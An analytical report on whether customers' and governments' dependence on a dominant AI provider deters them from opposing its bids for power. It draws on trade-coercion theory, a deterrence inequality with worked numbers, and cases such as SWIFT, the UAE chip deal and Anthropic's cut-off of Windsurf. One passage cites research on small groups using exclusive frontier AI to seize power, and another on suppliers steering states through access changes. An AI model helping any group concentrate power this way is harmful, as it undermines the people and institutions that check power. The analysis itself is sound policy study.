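# Dependence on a dominant AI provider as a deterrent to resistance

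## What it means to depend on one AI provider

A firm or government depends on a dominant AI provider when it runs essential work on that provider's AI and could not quickly replace it. It may depend on a model (the trained system that reads a request and produces an answer), on the cloud service that runs the model, or on the chips in the cloud company's data centres. A few companies supply most of each, and most of those companies are under the authority of the US or Chinese government. Economists usually treat this dependence as a matter of prices and competition. This report is about a political question, which is whether customers and their governments would still oppose a supplier, or the state with authority over it, if it tried to gain more power and they might lose the service by opposing it.

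### One hospital, three layers

The staff of a hypothetical hospital group use AI to summarise patient records, draft discharge letters and sort incoming referrals. Over two years, the group has cut most of the clerical posts once needed for this work. Its software sends every request to one company's model. The model runs in the data centres of a cloud company, which rents out computing power and may also be the company that built the model. The chips are probably Nvidia's and were probably made in Taiwan.

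In a policy brief that draws on their 2025 paper *The AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud, training data, models and user-facing applications. Training data matter mainly before the model exists, and the application here is the hospital's own software. That leaves chips, cloud and models as the layers at which an outsider can stop the hospital's work.

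At the model layer, the developer can close the hospital's account, withdraw the model or serve it more slowly. A government can force the developer to do so if it has jurisdiction, meaning legal authority to order a company to grant or refuse access. In June 2026, for example, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses using those models through different cloud platforms all lost them at once, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. A second cloud contract would not have kept our hospital's access to them.

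The cloud company can suspend the hospital's account, and the company's home government can order it to. If a rival cloud offers the same model, the hospital can move, but Gambacorta and Shreeti point to two obstacles, the fees that cloud companies charge for taking data out and proprietary software that does not run elsewhere.

Losing a chip supplier does harm more slowly, because the chips already installed keep working. Shortages develop as demand grows and old hardware fails. The cloud company, or a government that wants to build its own data centre, is directly exposed, while the hospital might notice only higher prices or rationed capacity. The US government has restricted China's supply in this way since October 2022, when it tightened its controls on advanced semiconductors.

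One company can also occupy several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs the world's third-largest cloud and sells its Gemini models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how such links reinforce each other: a firm that already owns a global cloud can reserve scarce processors for itself, give developers cloud credits and build its own model into software that customers already use. A hospital that changes models may therefore still pay the same company for a lower layer, such as cloud computing.

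### How hard the trade is to replace

A party that can stop the work may have a lot of influence or only a little. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), mainly through Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller states of south-eastern Europe. That trade made up a large part of those countries' commerce but a small part of Germany's. Either side could end it, but doing so would have hurt the small country far more, and Hirschman argued that this asymmetry gave Germany influence over its partners' policy. In his account, the difficulty of replacing the trade matters more than its volume.

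Hirschman argued that a country's influence over a trading partner depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped, and the strength of the vested interests the trade had created in its economy. Exporters who depended on the German market, for example, had strong reason to lobby their own governments on Germany's behalf. Hospital managers might similarly urge the health ministry to avoid a dispute with the company whose model writes their discharge letters, even if nobody at the company asked them to.

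Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes *sensitivity*, the harm a country suffers before it has changed its policies, from *vulnerability*, the harm that remains after it has adapted. In their example, two countries that import the same share of their petroleum look equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can turn to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable.

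Now suppose two hospital groups lose the same model on the same Monday. By Tuesday both have a backlog, so they are about equally sensitive. The first has already tested a second model and is back to normal within a fortnight, at a somewhat higher price. The second let its clerks go and never tested anything else, and it is still struggling in the spring. Reports of outages, which are plentiful, mostly measure sensitivity. A threat that could keep a government quiet for years has to rest largely on vulnerability, which is much harder to observe in advance. (Sensitivity still counts for something. A minister three weeks from an election may not care that the wards will be fine by Christmas.)

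### Hubs, chokepoints and SWIFT

Both books are mainly about pairs of countries. In 2019, the political scientists Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that studying pairs leaves out a kind of power that comes from the shape of a whole network.

Networks can develop hubs without anyone planning them. A newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a point that already has many connections. Many services become more useful as more people use them, which attracts still more users. Operators save money by routing traffic through a few centres, and what they learn from that traffic helps them run the centres better. Once a hub exists, a challenger must offer a better product and also persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Because American and other Western firms led the most recent wave of globalisation, many of the resulting hubs ended up in a handful of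 rich countries, above all the United States.

A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also learn about others from the traffic passing through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

To have this power, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and states that share jurisdiction may have to act together. It also needs a domestic law that lets officials demand the records or order the exclusion, and an agency that can enforce it. A state that has the hub but lacks such a law or agency may get only one of the two effects, or neither.

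Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system, and European banks and American rivals worried about becoming dependent on it. So they built SWIFT as a cooperative under their joint control, with headquarters near Brussels, and it carried its first message in 1977. The banks avoided depending on one competitor, but nearly all of them came to depend on SWIFT, which by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

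In 1992 an intergovernmental body against money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, and it kept resisting such requests for much of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which were especially hard for SWIFT to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia. In an example of the panopticon effect, SWIFT secretly supplied records for American counterterrorism for years.

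SWIFT became a chokepoint for Iran in 2012. A US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal lifted it. After the US left the deal in 2018 and threatened to restore the restrictions, SWIFT delisted key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections.

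Farrell and Newman call their cases a plausibility probe. Iran faced an oil embargo and other sanctions at the same time as the SWIFT ban, so nobody can say what the ban achieved by itself. The case is better evidence of how a hub responds to government pressure than of how a cutoff affects its target. SWIFT did not want to be an instrument of policy, but that mattered little once a government with jurisdiction and working institutions had decided to use it as one.

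Their second case, the internet, supports the point about institutions. The United States had jurisdiction over many of the central companies and cables and used them heavily for surveillance. But it mostly did not shut other countries out, because it lacked the legal tools to make its technology companies do so and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

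### What changes when the hub is a product

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to advanced AI, but their hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, instead of Farrell and Newman's network. I think this change matters more than it first appears to.

A customer can leave an AI provider without organising others to leave too, which removes one of the strongest sources of lock-in in the original theory. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so there would be no point in one bank leaving by itself. But a hospital uses a model because it writes good summaries, and these would stay good even if every other hospital stopped using it.

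Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market that is hard to weaponize, since many suppliers sell much the same thing and no single point controls the flow. Whether AI models resemble oil or SWIFT depends on how many suppliers offer models of similar quality for a given task. Lower in the supply chain, the market looks more like SWIFT. Programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, partly because it has become the industry standard, and this makes rival chips harder to adopt even when they are good.

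Another difference is that SWIFT belongs to the banks that use it, while an AI company has its own aims. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, and their jurisdiction condition mostly doesn't apply to a company acting for itself, because the company already controls the accounts and often the servers. It is unclear whether the company could carry out a threat without losing more than it gained, and whether its government would let it.

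The panopticon effect could also reach further than it does with payment messages, which show who paid whom, because requests to a model may contain a patient's record or a ministry's draft of a law that would regulate the provider. Contracts can restrict what the provider keeps and reads, but the customer has to trust that the provider honours them.

### How concentrated each layer is

The broadest figures describe countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects to build national AI capability. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, reports that 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, though this figure uses data from June 2025. It also attributes "virtually all" of the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2026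 to companies in the two countries. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk's coverage of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, but this count does not account for their size.

Amazon held 26 per cent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). This market includes rented computing infrastructure, rented platforms for running software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. Together the three companies held 61 per cent, compared with 63 per cent a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

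The definition of the market changes the companies' share by more than that. For the first quarter of 2026, Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) gives the same three companies 63 per cent of the whole market but 67 per cent of public cloud services. Only about a third of the market is AI-specific services, so these shares are a rough guide to who runs the models. Some model developers have also become cloud suppliers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists SpaceX/xAI, with 3 per cent, and Anthropic, with 2 per cent, among the ten largest.

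Chips look the most concentrated. The best-known estimate, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at over 90 per cent, but it uses data from about 2024. CNAS found that Nvidia supplied 45 per cent of the national infrastructure projects in its index as of June 2026. The two figures are not evidence of a decline, because the second counts projects regardless of size and some entries in the index name no chip supplier. Nvidia's position also doesn't settle who controls the supply, since even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan.

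The model layer is the hardest to measure. Gambacorta and Shreeti counted more than 300 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) but only a handful of firms behind them, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as dominant. The gap between the leaders has narrowed. In May 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points on a performance leaderboard; by March 2026 the lead was 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford index. None of these figures shows the share of work in hospitals, banks or ministries that runs on any one company's model, which would be the most useful number to have.

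Whether a developer is a *dominant provider*, meaning a supplier its customers could not quickly replace, therefore depends a good deal on the customer. Taken together, the figures suggest a trade-off for anyone who wants to threaten to cut off supply. Withdrawing a model harms customers within hours, but close substitutes seem most plentiful for models. Chips are much harder to replace, but withholding them takes far longer to cause harm.

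Governments are already trying to depend less on foreign AI providers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 national AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023, and reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Yet national data centres built to avoid American clouds usually run on American chips. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects it counts disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

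### Deterring resistance and forcing a concession

A threat to withdraw access can aim to keep someone from acting or to make them act. Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), called the first deterrence and the second compellence. Cutting off Iran's banks was compellence, because the demand was public, the pressure was to last until Iran gave way, and anyone could see whether it had.

Deterrence is as hard to rule out as it is to prove, because it leaves little evidence. If a health ministry drops a plan to regulate an AI company because it fears its hospitals will lose access to the company's AI, outsiders see only that no regulation appears. They would see the same if the ministry liked the company, had been persuaded by lobbyists, or had never cared about the issue. The company may not even have made a threat, because officials can work out the risk for themselves. Deterrence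 also requires the ministry to believe that access will continue if it stays quiet, which people tend to forget. If the provider might cut it off anyway, the ministry has little reason to hold back.

*Resistance* here means any act by a dependent that opposes an attempt by the provider or its government to gain more power. Examples include passing a regulation, suing, refusing new terms and joining a coalition of other customers or states. Negotiating the price doesn't count, nor does switching to a rival because its model is better. Those who resist may not be the ones who suffer the consequences. For example, a hospital may lose its software because a parliament passed a law.

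Opinions differ on how strongly this dependence deters resistance. Some argue that it does deter, because customers and governments can see what they would lose and so will not oppose the provider's bid. Sceptics reply that the threat of losing service is weak, because rivals would take the customers, or self-defeating, because everyone else will prepare to leave each time the threat is used. Others argue that governments hold the leverage, because the state with jurisdiction over the company can order it to cut off service or keep it running.

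## The case that dependence makes resistance too costly

On this view, a dominant provider may never have to defeat its potential opponents, because many of them will decide not to resist. A government may dislike the provider's bid for more power and hope that somebody else stops it. But if the government resists, it might achieve little and could lose the AI that its hospitals run on. If enough governments and firms reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them wanted it to fail.

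Companies have a motive to make such bids. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm with market power can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to want it. The firm can then use that influence to protect its market position.

### When a dependent gains by resisting

Suppose several governments plan to sue to stop a dominant provider from buying its last serious rival. A health ministry whose hospitals run on the provider's model must decide whether to join them. It gains by joining if

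Δp × B > C + q × L × T × (1 − s)

This inequality is the *deterrence condition*. The left side is the expected benefit of joining and the right side is the expected cost.

- Δp is the amount by which the ministry's joining raises the lawsuit's chance of success.
- B is the value that the ministry places on success.
- C is the direct cost of joining, such as legal fees and staff time.
- q is the chance that the provider retaliates by cutting off the service.
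- L is the loss for each month without the service.
- T is the *replacement time*, the months the hospitals need to restore their work.
- s is the *replacement share*, the part of the lost work that a fallback can take over at once.

Δp, the amount by which the ministry's joining raises the coalition's chance of winning, is usually much smaller than that chance itself. If the other governments would win anyway, the ministry adds nothing by joining and can benefit from the result without taking any risk. Similarly, q should count only the extra risk of losing the service that comes from resisting, not the risk the ministry would face anyway.

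This example uses made-up numbers, in millions of pounds. Joining raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points (Δp = 0.2) and the ministry values success at 100, so the expected benefit is 20. Joining costs 2 directly. The chance of retaliation is 50 per cent, each month without the service costs 10, and the hospitals need six months to recover. If the hospitals have no fallback (s = 0), the expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 10 × 6 = 32, which exceeds the benefit, so the ministry does not join.

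Now suppose a second model can immediately take over 60 per cent of the work (s = 0.6). The expected loss from retaliation falls from 30 to 12, the total cost falls to 14, and the ministry joins the lawsuit.

With these numbers, a fallback would change the ministry's decision if it covered more than 40 per cent of the work, so it could be much worse than the original. Cutting the replacement time to less than 3.6 months would also change the decision, even with no fallback. But without a fallback, the ministry stays quiet if the chance of retaliation by the provider is above 30 per cent, so retaliation doesn't have to be likely to deter it.

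The condition is a simplification. It treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10, but a minister responsible for intensive care might not consider them equal. It also spreads the loss evenly over the months, though the first weeks are probably the worst.

It also looks at only one dependent at a time, but a risk that is too high for one ministry acting alone may be acceptable to ten acting together. Suppose the provider would readily cut off one ministry but would lose too much by cutting off ten, and the chance of retaliation against each falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if they all join. If nothing else changes, each ministry's expected cost without a fallback drops from 32 to 14, and joining becomes worthwhile. But no ministry wants to go first, and each has to trust the others to follow. A provider that wants to prevent a coalition may therefore need to frighten only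 the first few ministries that would join.

### Why power grows faster than market share

The damage from a cut-off depends on what the customer can still buy afterwards. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a standard formula from trade economics to show why this makes a supplier's power grow faster than its market share. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share w of its spending on some input, the effective price of that input is multiplied by

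(1 − w)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The effective price is what the buyer must spend to get the same useful amount from the remaining suppliers. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's version with another's. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales by about 2 per cent. The formula applies only when σ is greater than 1.

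The multiplier above follows from the way economists combine several suppliers' versions of a product into one price index, P. When σ is constant, P^(1 − σ) is a sum with one term per supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share of w leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum. Raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the price multiplier.

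| Share of spending lost (w) | Price multiplier if σ = 2 | Price multiplier if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |

If σ is 2, a supplier that grows from 85 to 95 per cent of the market triples the price increase it can inflict, because its rivals' combined share falls from 15 to 5 per cent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative supplier with a share of just 10 per cent can protect a small or medium-sized economy from much of the coercion. The same formula gives that alternative supplier very little power over the economy.

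The market shares in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how much losing a provider would raise a buyer's effective price. If σ were 2, losing Amazon's cloud (26 per cent of the world market) would multiply the average buyer's effective price by about 1.35. Losing Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, perhaps because the US government ordered all three to stop serving the buyer, would multiply it by about 2.6. For Nvidia's chips, the multiplier would be at least 10 if the company still has the 90 per cent share that economists estimated from older data.

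No one knows the right σ for AI models, and it matters as much as market share. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for other goods and services, but warn that such figures are notoriously hard to estimate. For a supplier with 90 per cent of the market, a σ of 1.78 gives a multiplier of about 19, while a σ of 6 gives only about 1.6. If AI models are as interchangeable as the leaderboards suggest, a company could dominate the market and still have little power over its customers.

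The formula also assumes that a buyer spreads its spending across suppliers and has time to rearrange it, which fits a national economy better than a single hospital that uses one model for everything. The economists say they are modelling the medium run, after firms have adjusted as well as they can, so their estimates leave out the first weeks of disruption.

### How a dominant power builds and uses dependence

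The deterrence condition takes the provider's behaviour as given. Clayton and colleagues also ask how a dominant power would use and strengthen its position. The coercer in their models, which they call a *hegemon*, is a government such as that of the United States or China, so applying their results to an AI company takes some care.

The hegemon tells a foreign firm to accept its demands or lose access to inputs that the hegemon controls. The firm accepts if its profits with access, minus the cost of the demands, are at least as high as its profits without access. The difference between its profits with and without access is the most the hegemon can make it give up. This is close to the deterrence condition, except that here refusal always leads to a cut-off (q = 1).

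The hegemon can widen the gap between its inputs and the alternatives by making its own more attractive or the alternatives worse, and low prices can do both. For example, China can gain power by subsidising its exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from making the goods themselves. An AI company's discounts and free cloud credits could have the same effect, even if the company has no political motive.

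A threat is also stronger when it covers several relationships at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes the hegemon's power to this ability to combine threats. Its example is a government that can suspend a target's access to both the dollar-based financial system and semiconductors, so that a target that resists on one matter loses access to both. A ministry that gets its AI model, cloud storage and office software from one company could likewise lose all three at once, which would raise L well above the value of the model.

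The hegemon must also choose whether to threaten firms or their government, a choice that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger study in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026). Suppose Washington wants a small European country to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The equipment becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives it up considers only its own loss, but it also makes the equipment less useful to everyone else, so the next firm has less reason to refuse Washington's demand.

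A government is harder to pressure than a single organization in one respect, because it takes losses across the country into account. But by threatening the government, the hegemon can use its power over one industry to change what happens in another. In an AI dispute, a provider might pressure hospitals first. Hospital groups could abandon a home-grown medical model one after another to keep their contracts, until the health ministry had no national alternative left.

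These results are theoretical, and the economists' estimates of real-world power use 2019 data on finance and trade, not AI. The economists also assume that cutting off one small firm costs the hegemon nothing, but an AI company that did this would lose revenue and perhaps other customers.

The targets in these models resist coercion. In the simplest version, the hegemon can take all the gains that a country gets from using its service. Each country then does best by shutting the service out and subsidising its own, and all of them end up worse off than they would have been without the coercion. The economists describe this as an extreme outcome. A hegemon can prevent it by committing to limit its demands, which keeps other countries in its network and leaves the hegemon with more power. Restraint is therefore hard to interpret, because a provider that never threatens anyone may lack the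 power to do so or may be protecting the power it has.

### Rented AI as a counterweight

A dependent that resists loses access to AI, which it may also need in order to resist. A government that expects a conflict with a powerful company or state would normally want more investigators, better intelligence and stronger cyber defences. If it gets these by renting AI from its opponent, the opponent can take them away when the conflict starts.

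Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare this with air power. A country that flies from borrowed aircraft carriers or another country's airfields may lose access to them, however good its pilots are. They propose measuring a country's *AI sovereignty* partly by the fraction of its AI computing power that it controls itself. Consider a country with ten units of computing power, nine of them rented. It has ten units in a dispute with its neighbour but only one in a dispute with the company or state that rents it the other nine. (That states will manipulate each other's access to AI is one of the paper's assumptions, not something it shows.)

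*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises a related worry. People who try to seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI that did their work would weaken this check. The paper warns especially about a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems, and it deals mainly with what such a group could do rather than with customers who are afraid to lose a service. But the two problems would make each other worse, because the group could keep its best AI for itself and leave its opponents with only what it was still willing to rent them.

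*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how a commercial supplier can shape a state's military decisions without formal authority over them. The supplier can build refusals and restrictions into the model, change the model through updates, or suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access. The paper argues that once an institution has built its work around one family of models, the mere possibility of such changes to access changes the supplier's bargaining power.

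Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* treats the war in Ukraine as a preview. Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the company's head, Elon Musk, could affect the fighting by deciding where it worked. In 2022, for example, he declined a request to enable it near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Starlink isn't an AI service, and Ukraine was fighting Russia rather than SpaceX. But the episode shows a private supplier limiting what a government could do in a war, and Ukraine kept using the service because it had no comparable alternative.

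This argument concerns the expected benefit of resistance, the left side of the deterrence condition. The ministry with the good fallback joined the lawsuit because its expected benefit of 20 exceeded its expected cost of 14. Suppose the governments suing the provider also use its AI to search millions of documents for evidence, and would have to finish the case with weaker tools. If that halves Δp to 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 10, which is less than the cost, and the ministry stays out.

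A fallback AI can be good enough to keep hospitals running but too weak to win a contest against the provider. A discharge letter only has to be accurate and readable, but in a contest the dependent's AI has to compete with the provider's best AI, which may be better than anything the provider sells.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of resistance. A court can block a merger and a parliament can pass a law without frontier AI, so the provider can't stop them by cutting off access. The argument is much stronger for intelligence work, cyber security and war, where the quality of each side's AI might decide the result. It would apply to courts and regulators only if they came to need AI to understand the company they were dealing with.

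### How the cost of leaving grows

The longer an organisation uses AI, the harder it may be to work without it. Marciniak notes that the power of a chokepoint depends not only on market share but also on switching costs, the stocks that buyers hold, and how long it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. A country that fears an oil embargo can store oil, but a hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters can't stockpile next year's letters. Its closest equivalent to a reserve is a tested second model and enough staff who can still do the work themselves.

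That human reserve is expensive to maintain, and it shrinks without anyone deciding to give it up. In the first year, the hospital group's former clerks are still around and its doctors remember how to write a full summary. Five years later, many of the clerks have left, new doctors have never done the job without AI, and nobody has updated the paper forms. T has risen and s has fallen, although the provider has only supplied a good service. On this view, customers become easier to deter partly because they are satisfied with the service.

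Deskilled staff can relearn a task, and a customer that moves to another AI model may not need the old skills. Deskilling matters most when a customer loses all suitable AI at once, for instance because one government controls every good supplier.

Cyber defence is harder to suspend while an organisation looks for a replacement, because attacks continue in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. If attacks become this cheap and defenders need similar AI to find weaknesses first, a government that lost access to its models would face growing losses for as long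 as it went without them.

In July 2026, the available substitutes did not yet match the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an *open-weight model* from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap might have been smaller for ordinary customers. The test also measured attack rather than defence.

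Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A government could reduce much of its present risk by fixing those, with or without advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependence will become more dangerous as the models improve, which gives little reason to think that fear for cyber defence is already keeping governments quiet.

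### Punishing one customer and warning the rest

A provider can deter many customers by publicly cutting off one, because the others may then raise their estimates of q. In the example above, a ministry with no fallback would join the lawsuit if it put the chance of retaliation at 20 per cent, since its expected cost would be 14. If it then saw the provider punish another government and raised its estimate to 40 per cent, the expected cost would rise to 26 and it would stay out.

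A business dispute in 2025 shows how such a warning might work. Windsurf, a start-up, sold an AI coding tool that used an Anthropic model by default. *AI Neutrality* (2026) recounts that Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, might buy the start-up. According to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, an Anthropic co-founder openly gave the possible purchase as the reason.

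Other start-ups could learn from Windsurf's case that a provider might drop them if they moved too close to a rival. But Windsurf wasn't resisting a bid for political power, and a company can decline to supply a competitor without any wider plan to intimidate. The case shows that a provider will sometimes give up a customer for strategic reasons. Showing deterrence would require evidence that other customers turned down deals or kept quiet because of what happened to Windsurf.

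The provider may be able to deter resistance without making an example of anyone. Just Security claims that dependence creates leverage by itself, and Marciniak similarly suggests that reliance on foreign suppliers may, even without formal coercion, limit a government's freedom to make policy. For example, officials may weaken a new rule before the company has seen it.

AI companies may face a similar pressure. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI alignment methods could serve censorship, argues that model developers that want access to a large market such as China have to follow its censorship laws. Because maintaining a different model for each region is costly, they may apply the strictest country's rules to all their users, which the paper calls "preemptive obedience". Here the companies fear losing access, and the state that controls the market has the leverage. This is only an analogy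 for a hospital or ministry that fears losing a model, and the paper presents global compliance as a risk rather than a documented result.

Early compliance is the most worrying part of the dependence view and the hardest to test, because a government that keeps quiet may be either afraid or content. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by looking for earlier drafts of a rule, or by comparing similar governments that depend on the provider to different degrees. If the theory is right, a government with a working fallback will oppose the provider more often than one without, even when both dislike the provider's actions.

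### Did access buy the UAE's compliance?

The United Arab Emirates has accepted political conditions in return for American AI technology. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, G42, said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

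To meet these conditions, the UAE gave up some of its freedom to work with China, a freedom it had valued, because the United States controlled the better chips. A supporter of the dependence view could reasonably argue that if a rich state with many other partners gives in, poorer and more dependent states will too.

But most of this looks more like a bargain than deterrence. The United States wanted the UAE to take specific steps, such as removing equipment and tightening controls, not just to refrain from opposition. The UAE also received a great deal in return. Much of what it stood to lose was future supply, so refusing would have denied it something it wanted rather than shut down hospitals and ministries that already relied on the technology.

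It is hard to call the deal an ordinary bargain, because Washington had helped create the need for it. In 2023, the US extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to much of the Middle East. Whether the offer counts as a threat or a promise depends on the starting point. The UAE was bargaining to recover access it had before 2023, but that access was new compared with what it had just before the deal.

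In Clayton and colleagues' theory of coercion, targets comply voluntarily when access is worth more to them than what they must give up for it, whether they face an attractive bargain or a frightening threat. By their definition, the United States clearly exercised power over the UAE. But the dependence view needs to show that the UAE kept quiet about an American bid for more power because it was afraid of losing its AI, and that does not follow.

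The deal may matter more in later years. As more Emirati ministries and companies run their work on the new campus, L and T will rise, and so will the cost of refusing the next American demand. The UAE made the deal freely in 2025, but by 2030 it could find such demands much harder to refuse.

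## The case that the threat is weak or defeats itself

Sceptics accept that losing an essential AI service would hurt customers, but they doubt that a provider would withdraw it, that customers would cope as badly as those customers fear, and that the provider could use the threat often before customers left.

Each of these doubts concerns a different part of the deterrence condition. If a cut-off would cost the provider too much, the chance of retaliation (q) is close to zero. If people adapt well, the replacement time (T) will be shorter and the replacement share (s) larger than expected. And if threatened customers build alternatives, they have less to lose next time.

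### When a cut-off pays

Suppose the health ministry ignores the danger and joins the lawsuit against the provider's purchase of its last serious rival. The threat has failed, and the provider must decide whether to carry it out. Cutting off the hospitals can't undo the ministry's decision to sue. It helps only if the ministry then withdraws, or if other governments take fright and drop out. It pays if

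g × V > M × D + K

- g is the amount by which the cut-off raises the provider's chance of getting what it wants.
- V is the value that the provider places on getting it.
- M is the monthly profit it makes from the target.
- D is the number of months for which it loses that profit. This may be much longer than the cut-off, because the customer may not come back.
- K is the profit it loses when other customers leave or spend less because of what they saw.

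In an invented example, again in millions of pounds, the provider values the purchase at 2,000 and makes 1 a month from the hospitals, which would stay away for two years if cut off. If cutting them off raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, the provider gains 20 and loses 24, so the threat is empty even if no other customer reacts. If it raises the chance by 5 points, the provider gains 100 and still loses 24, so it should go ahead unless the reaction of other customers would cost it more than 76.

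An ordinary company would often lose more than it gained by punishing one customer. Punishment can be worthwhile, however, for a provider that values lasting dominance at 50,000. Raising its chance of dominance by one percentage point is then worth 500, so it could lose the hospitals and many other customers and still gain overall. The dependence view is mainly about such providers, so evidence about how normal businesses treat their customers is only partly relevant.

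The threat also doesn't need to be very believable, since a 30 per cent chance of retaliation was about enough to keep a ministry with no fallback out of the lawsuit. To reassure such a ministry, a sceptic has to show that a cut-off is unlikely, and evidence that it would hurt the provider's business may not be enough.

### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had to disclose its finances, so we can roughly estimate the right-hand side. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Around 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months.

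A customer paying $10 million a year accounts for about 0.015 per cent of that revenue, so losing that customer alone would barely affect Anthropic. But if the cut-off led all the other customers to spend 0.1 per cent less, Anthropic would lose about $68 million a year, nearly seven times what the customer paid. The cost of cutting off almost any single customer therefore depends on K, the reaction of the others.

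The exceptions are the largest customers and whole groups of countries. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending. Customers outside the United States provided slightly more than a third of sales. If that share was the same in late 2026, withdrawing from every foreign market would cost the company about $23 billion a year.

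Carrying out the threat would cost Anthropic's partners money too. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through their cloud platforms and kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies also own stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing power, so Anthropic has good reason not to annoy them.

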